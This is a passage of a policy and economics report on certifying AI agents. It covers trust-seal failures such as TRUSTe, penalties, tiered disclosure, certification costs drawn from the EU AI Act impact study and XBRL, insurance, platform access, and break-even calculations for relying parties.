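People do use such information if they see it at the right moment. Cranor describes a laboratory study in which 89 people bought two items with their own credit cards, using a search engine that could rate shops' privacy policies. The shops with the best policies charged the most. Most people bought from the cheapest shops when they saw no ratings, but a significant number paid extra for better privacy when ratings were shown. The ratings had the most influence when they appeared in the search results, before anyone had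 visited a shop. A risk officer should likewise see the scope, the version and the failures on one screen before approving access, with a link to the full file.

### Trust seals and adverse selection

An independent issuer should make false declarations rarer only if it checks for them. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 of the sites with P3P compact policies. Of those, 134 (34%) had errors in their compact policies, the same rate as in the whole sample. TRUSTe acknowledged that its routine reviews didn't cover P3P.

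Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seals were good evidence about the sites that displayed them. He used ratings of about half a million popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites as an ordinary user would. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's programs on virtual computers to look for spyware.

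| Group | Websites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he controlled for popularity and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. One site with the seal, maxmoolah.com, offered free gifts, and a test email address given to it received 485 emails a week.

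By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe's seals became a bad sign, not just an uninformative one, through adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people its maker would least want. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust, and TRUSTe made the seal easy to get. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, collected up to $7,999 a year from each, and revoked two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

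TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, which Edelman had circulated before publication. It replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. That is compatible with Edelman's findings, since an issuer that rejects 12% of applicants can still end up with a bad list if enough bad sites apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned privacy policies, so some sites may have deserved their seals and visitors may have read too much into them. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

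BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, evaluated applicants in more detail and did better. But the numbers are small, and even if its members had been no better than other sites, there would have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer bad ones. The extra work also created a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals when Edelman checked, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

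### How far this applies to agents

Safety certificates for agents can be unreliable because vendors write the declarations and often pay the issuer too. An issuer that barely tests should also expect more and more weak agents on its list, because an unknown vendor with a weak agent has much to gain from an easy certificate, while a well-known vendor can win customers without one.

Relying parties such as banks are in a stronger position than web users were with P3P, a standard for machine-readable website privacy policies. Cranor found that almost nobody outside groups of privacy experts had heard of P3P, and web users couldn't see what Facebook did with a cookie. A bank has staff and contracts, and it can refuse access. It can also test some claims directly, for example by requesting a $1,001 transfer from a test account to check a $1,000 limit. A small shop, or an agent that hires another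 agent without asking anyone, is much closer to the web user's position.

The penalty for a false statement has to exceed what the issuer gains from making it. In 2014, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013 while telling the public that it reviewed every member yearly. TRUSTe said these were less than 10% of its reviews, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which is less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped.

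Advocacy groups called the sum far too low. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports the FTC's reply that the sum was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it skipped. That is a weak deterrent, because a company that pays back only part of its gain still profits. If one offence in five is detected, the penalty has to exceed five times the gain to make offending unprofitable on average.

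Companies risk more when they deceive the US government about security. The law firm WSGR counts eight companies that settled in 2025, for almost $40 million in total. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*, prosecutors in a criminal case against a contractor's former manager argue that false statements about required security controls are enough for charges if the government relied on them, even without a breach. A private buyer can write a similar rule into its contract, requiring the vendor to pay a fixed sum for a false entry even if no one lost money.

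**Random checks.** SiteAdvisor's method, in which a tester poses as an ordinary customer, would work for agents. If a registry picked 5% of its certificates at random each quarter, a vendor with a false claim would have about a 19% chance of being checked within a year. Checks this infrequent are useful only if the penalties are large.

**Published refusals and withdrawals.** An issuer should publish how many applicants it refused and name the agents whose certificates it withdrew. TRUSTe made only two revocations in ten years, which was a warning sign to anyone who knew the number. A high refusal rate is harder to interpret because it can result from strict tests or poor applicants. Edelman also suggests publishing complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

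**Issuers who bear losses.** TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine's terms disclaimed liability. Edelman proposes making such issuers liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Until the law makes them liable, a relying party should read the issuer's terms early, because test results are worth less when the issuer accepts no responsibility for them. Insurance can give an issuer a stake in the outcome, though AIUC has one only for the agents it insures.

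### Details that help an attacker

A detailed public certificate is also useful to criminals. A thief who knew that the bill-paying agent could send each payee at most $1,000 a day would know to open several accounts. An attacker could use the model's name and version to choose which published attacks to try, and a list of untested rules to decide where to start. Vendors also have commercial reasons to withhold details. According to Cranor, some companies criticised P3P for exposing the "gory detail" of their privacy practices.

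Secrecy is weak protection for a limit, because a thief can find it by trying a few transfers. It is much more valuable for a weakness that the vendor hasn't repaired yet. The usual compromise is tiered access, in which different readers see different parts of the file. For a payments agent, the tiers might look like this:

| Reader | What the reader can see |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Issuer, who paid, purpose, main limits, dates, status, and the trials and failures for each claim |
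| Relying parties under contract | Exact versions, tools, all limits, untested rules and test reports |
| Auditors and regulators | Successful attacks, unrepaired weaknesses and logs |

The public file should contain a hash of each restricted file, so a bank can confirm it received the same test report as other banks. Short entries, such as a model's name, are easy to guess from their hashes, so the issuer should add a long random string to each one before hashing it.

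Dividing a certificate into public and restricted parts lets a vendor hide bad results, so the failure counts belong in the public part. The restricted parts can also leak, since a criminal can sign up as a customer. The vendor should therefore tell relying parties which actions an unrepaired weakness affects and when it expects to fix it, but share the working attack only with the auditor.

An agent that meets another for the first time can read only the public part of the other's certificate. That may be enough to let the other agent look up an opening time or a price. Before the other agent may move money, the two agents' owners need a contract, and somebody has to read the rest of the certificate.

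## What certificates cost and what they return

The deployer usually pays for a certificate, but much of the benefit goes to relying parties, who no longer have to investigate the agent from scratch. Whether the money is well spent depends mainly on how many relying parties use the certificate and how often the agent changes.

### Who bears which cost

| Cost | Who bears it | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
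| Writing the first file | Deployer, with the developer's help | More tools, limits and countries |
| Building and running tests | Deployer | More claims, and claims about rarer failures |
| Outside audit | Usually the deployer | A longer period or a wider scope |
| Retesting after changes | Deployer | Frequent releases |
| Signing, status files and logs | Deployer and issuer | More actions to record, and longer retention |
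| Delayed releases | Deployer and its customers | Slow tests |
| Wrong statements | The signer, and relying parties that can't recover their losses | Promises that go beyond the evidence |

The most detailed estimate for comparable work comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission before it proposed the AI Act. The study puts documents and record-keeping for one AI product at €4,390 a year, which covers about 37 hours of work and a twentieth of a data officer's time. Meeting all five planned requirements would cost €29,277 a year. Robustness and accuracy make up the largest part of that total, at €10,733, while documents and record-keeping make up only 15%. A certificate's budget will probably divide similarly, with most of the money going to evidence and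 little to the certificate file.

The estimate is probably too low. It assumes labour costs €32 an hour, which most experts at one of the study's workshops thought unrealistic for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues also acknowledge that waiting for certification costs a company money, but don't estimate how much. The total also excludes the cost of a false statement, which can exceed all the other costs. The eight settlements in 2025 over false security claims to the US government averaged about $5 million.

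### Disputed estimates and published prices

A company pays far more if it also has to set up a quality management system, the internal procedures for developing and checking its products. For a company with 100 employees and one AI product, Renda and colleagues estimate €193,000 to €330,050 in one-off costs, plus €71,400 a year. The figures came from a health software expert at Philips, and six of 11 workshop respondents considered them the most realistic available.

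Mueller used the study to argue against the proposed law in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He warned that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion estimate applied the full cost to all AI spending, although the study's estimates were based on only 10% of AI systems being high-risk and on companies already doing some of the work.

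CEPS is right about the €31 billion. It also called the €400,000 too high, but the study's own first-year estimate for a company without a quality system goes up to €401,450. The underlying disagreement is over how many companies lack such a system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their assessment because they believed most AI companies already had quality systems. The Commission had a reason to prefer a low figure, and the law's critics had a reason to prefer a high one.

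Industry estimates remain high. The opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* in The Parliament Magazine cites a 2025 German AI Association study that estimated the annual cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification.

The consultancy Elevate reports ISO/IEC 42001 audit fees of $20,000 to $40,000 at Schellman and about $25,000 to $50,000 at two other certifiers. Elevate's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost Breakdown* puts preparation costs at two to three times the audit fee for most organisations. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, gives a range of £8,000 to more than £50,000 in the UK. Both companies sell help with preparation, so they benefit if it looks difficult.

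Certification is much cheaper when the tests are narrow and standardised. The OpenID Foundation's *Self-Certification Fee Schedule* lists a fee of about $1,000 in some cases for members to certify that their login software follows its standard. The FIDO Alliance's *User Authentication Certification Fees* lists $6,000 for a member's first certification of a login device and $1,200, a fifth as much, for a "delta" certification after a change. That ratio is a useful starting point for estimating the cost of a partial retest. These fees don't include the company's own work.

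### XBRL, the measured precedent

Most of these figures are forecasts or price quotes. The best precedent with measured results is XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format companies use to label the numbers in their accounts so that software can read them. In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules requiring it.

In an early survey described in *XBRL adoption increasing, eases over time*, 57% of companies said their first XBRL filing had taken more than 120 hours, and later filings took far less time. Prices later fell too. The AICPA and XBRL US, a non-profit that promotes the format, collected 2017 prices for 1,032 small companies that outsourced the work. The average was $5,476 a year, down from $10,000 in 2014. The median fell from $8,000 to $2,500, although one company still paid $51,500 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2018). Some of the fall may come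 from a change in the sample, because the earlier survey covered 1,299 companies (XBRL US, 2014).

Larger companies pay more. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) cites a Nasdaq survey of 139 companies that found a median cost of $7,500 per quarterly report. Nasdaq's listed companies have to pay these costs.

Estimates of the staff time XBRL requires differ widely. SEC staff estimate 53 hours per filing, while XBRL US, which promotes the format, surveyed 26 companies and arrived at about 22. The SEC staff kept their figure because the 26 companies might not be representative. For a company with four filings a year, the two estimates come to 212 hours and about 88. Since the SEC and XBRL US still disagree this much after 16 years, a precise estimate for agent certificates is unlikely now.

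Free checking software seems to have reduced errors. XBRL US (2016) reports that errors covered by its first set of rules fell by 64% in a year (70% among big companies and 60% among smaller ones). One typical rule flags a negative value where only a positive one makes sense. The count is the organisation's own and excludes errors the rules didn't cover. The rules also need upkeep. There were 160 by March 2025 (XBRL US, 2025), so whoever publishes a certificate schema should budget for many years of maintenance.

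Investors do use the files. CFA Institute (2018), an association of investment professionals, describes a study of filings by 880 small companies. Users accessed these filings about 12.5 million times between 2012 and 2015, and opened the XBRL version in 61% of cases. The SEC cites research linking the format to more informative share prices and a smaller advantage for insiders. It also lists three studies with contrary evidence, on investors, analysts' forecasts and the comparability of accounts.

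SEC staff also use the data to compare companies and find unusual figures. They analysed it in an investigation of cybersecurity disclosures that led to charges against four companies in 2024. The filing system can now check many fee calculations before a company submits them, which saves work for companies and the SEC.

The benefits were spread less evenly among the companies that paid. Some studies found lower audit fees after companies adopted XBRL, and one found that larger companies published their reports sooner but the smallest did not. Investors download the data for free. Agent certificates could easily divide costs and benefits the same way.

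A company that files in XBRL labels figures it already had to produce, while a deployer may have to run tests to produce the evidence for its certificate. XBRL's falling prices are therefore a good guide to the cost of writing the certificate file, but not to the cost of testing.

### Measured and expected benefits

| Benefit of a certificate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fewer questionnaires and faster purchasing | Expected, mainly by people promoting certification |
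| Cheaper supervision | Reported by the SEC for XBRL, expected for agents |
| Earlier discovery of faults | Measured for errors of form in XBRL; isolated examples for agents |
| Lower insurance premiums | Expected by an insurer |
| Access to platforms | Predicted by an economic model |

Why You Should Join makes the clearest prediction about purchasing, in a newsletter article that recommends AIUC as an employer. It expects AIUC's customers to answer fewer custom questionnaires and close sales sooner. This is plausible, but a buyer may ask for the certificate and still send its usual questionnaire. A simple test would be to record the hours and days each purchase takes, with and without a certificate, for agents of similar risk. FedRAMP's pilots can't settle this because they changed the requirements and the format at the same time.

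Tests can find faults before customers do. Tuan and Sanyal's pilot, for example, revealed that accents were missing from Vietnamese names. But a deployer could run the same tests without publishing a certificate, so finding such faults is a benefit of certification only if the deployer would otherwise have skipped the tests.

AIUC already sells insurance for AI agents, so Saparning goes too far in arguing that insurers can't price the risk of an AI system without a formal authorisation to deploy it. Pricing is difficult, though, because insurers normally rely on past losses, and agents have a short record. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview about AIUC's business, results from attacks on an agent can help where loss data are scarce. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's founder Kvist compares certified agents to cars with airbags and expects that they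 could get better terms.

Insurers will need to compare claims from certified and uncertified agents, much as car insurers can check whether airbags reduce claims. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones cause a claim each year, an insurer would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Until insurers have that data, a discount reflects their judgement about the tests. A 10% discount on a $20,000 premium also saves only $2,000, which may be small relative to the cost of certification.

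### Access to platforms

A certificate could also help an agent get access to a platform that would otherwise block it. Suppose a user wants an agent to compare prices and place orders through her account at an online shop. The shop may refuse all automated access to prevent fraud or protect its advertising income.

*Delegation Rights* analyses how a shop's power to block agents affects investment. A company that has adapted its agent to one shop can't recover that spending elsewhere, so the shop can threaten to block the agent and demand a large share of the profit. If a company expects this problem, which economists call hold-up, it will invest less. Giving every user a right to bring an agent would weaken the threat, but the agent's company would then bear only part of the harm from data leaks or overloaded servers.

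The proposed solution is a conditional right, under which the shop must admit an agent that its user has authorised and that meets a published safety standard, but may refuse any other. In the model, the user, the agent's company and the platform divide the profit by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. The right shifts profit from the platform to the user and the agent's company, who each gain one-sixth of what they could earn together without the platform's cooperation. If they could earn $60, each would gain $10 and the platform would lose $20, before any change in investment.

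The agent's company will seek certification only if it gains more than certification costs. A standard that is too strict therefore leaves the platform in control, while one that is too lenient admits unsafe agents. In a simulation with invented parameters, welfare falls short of the best achievable level by 19.5% when platforms decide, 17.5% when users decide and 9.5% under certification.

These percentages illustrate the argument and don't estimate any real market. The standard that gives the best result would require the agent's company to invest more than is in its own interest, so the company might need a subsidy or some relief from liability. The printed numbers also aren't fully consistent. With the stated parameters, the formula gives a risk of 0.15 / (1 + 2 × 1.96), or about 0.030, for a certified agent, but the results list 0.020.

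In the paper's shopping example, increased investment accounts for $3.73 billion of the simulated gain and lower risk for only $0.05 billion. The model therefore supports certificates more as a way to get past a platform's veto than as a safety measure.

A certificate limits a platform's power only if a law or contract obliges the platform to accept it. A platform that acts as certifier knows its own systems best but may use safety as an excuse to exclude a rival, and a government certifier may update its standards too slowly. *Delegation Rights* describes advantages of independent testers under public oversight, with recorded reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal.

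### A break-even example

Suppose the fictional payments company wants a third-party certificate for its bill-paying agent. All the figures below are illustrative:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing the first file | $5,000 |
| Building and running the tests | $30,000 |
| Outside audit | $20,000 |
| Signing and logging | $5,000 |
| **First-year cost before any changes** | **$60,000** |
| Retest after each change | $6,000 |

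The retest costs a fifth as much as the original tests, the same ratio as between FIDO's two fees.

Without a certificate, each bank would carry out its own review. That takes $4,000 of the bank's staff time and $2,000 of the company's, mostly for answering questions. With a certificate, the bank still spends $1,000 checking the file, so the two sides together save $5,000. If the agent changes *n* times a year, the number of relying parties needed to break even is:

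*N* = (60,000 + 6,000*n*) / 5,000

With one change a year, *N* is 13.2, so the certificate pays for itself with 14 relying parties. With monthly changes, it needs 27. The company could lower that to 17 by releasing its changes in four batches a year, but customers would wait longer for each improvement. If each monthly retest delays an improvement worth $500 a day by three days, the company loses another $18,000 over the year and needs 30 relying parties to break even.

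This calculation assumes that banks review the agent once and ignore later changes. A careful bank would check again after each one. If the certificate saves $1,000 on every such check, the formula becomes:

*N* = (60,000 + 6,000*n*) / (5,000 + 1,000*n*)

A certificate now breaks even at 11 relying parties with one change a year and at 8 with monthly changes. Frequent changes can make a certificate more worthwhile because one retest replaces a separate check by every bank.

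| Situation | One change a year | Monthly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Banks review the agent once | 14 | 27 |
| Banks also check every change | 11 | 8 |
| Banks review once, and the company would run all the tests anyway | 6 | 6 |

The last row leaves out the cost of tests and retests because the certificate doesn't cause it. A company that already tests its agent properly has much less to lose by certifying. But if half the banks ignore the certificate, the first figure in the table rises from 14 to 27.

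The example counts only the cost of reviews. A single prevented theft could be worth more than all the savings, but including that benefit would require estimating how many thefts the certificate prevents, which nobody has measured.

### Who should pay

For each bank that relies on the certificate, the company in the example saves only $2,000, while the bank saves the other $3,000. With one change a year, the company needs 33 banks to cover its costs. With 20 banks, the certificate would save money overall, but the company would lose $26,000 if it paid for the certificate alone.

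The company could recover the difference through its prices or charge banks for access to the full report. Banks could also commission the certificate together, which would make the issuer answerable to the banks that read it and avoid some of the problems of vendor-paid trust seals. But any bank that could read it without contributing would be tempted to let the others pay. An industry association could instead charge all its members a fee. For agents that mainly put outsiders at risk, there may be no buyer willing to pay, so a regulator would have to require or fund the certificate.

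Small companies have a harder time because many costs don't shrink with the business. Renda and colleagues estimate that a company with 50 employees and no quality system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product. That is only about a fifth less than a company twice its size would pay. Some interviewees said they might avoid regulated AI products altogether.

Shared tools would lower the cost of producing certificates. The SEC offers a fillable form that produces a machine-readable fee file for companies with no knowledge of XBRL, and a certificate registry could offer a similar form. Participants in Renda and colleagues' workshop also suggested shared platforms for quality management and pointed to Singapore's subsidies for testing. A stable schema would keep companies from paying for the same work twice. The European Commission warned in its Digital Omnibus proposal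 that missing standards and other delays could significantly raise the cost of complying with the AI Act.

### How AI changes the costs

Using AI to write the file reduces the total budget only slightly. If a language model cuts the cost of the first file from $5,000 to $500, the break-even point with one change a year falls only from 14 relying parties to 13. Also halving the cost of tests and retests would lower it to 9.

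AI can also make separate reviews cheaper. A bank's own model could read the vendor's documents, send questions and run some tests. Suppose this cuts the cost of a separate review from $6,000 to $2,000, while checking a certificate still costs $1,000. The certificate then saves each relying party only $1,000, and the break-even point rises from 9 relying parties to 44. The economic case for certificates could therefore weaken even as they become easier to produce. Certificates would still be useful where a bank can't do the work itself, for example because the vendor won't give every customer access to its code.

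Forgery becomes cheaper too. A company that spends $500 on an invented test report and a false certificate saves $65,500 compared with an honest competitor that changes its agent once a year. If relying parties detect one forgery in five, the penalty must exceed $327,500 to deter it. Better detection would allow a smaller penalty, but it requires paying for checks against independent records, and AI reduces the cost of those checks less than the cost of writing a convincing report.
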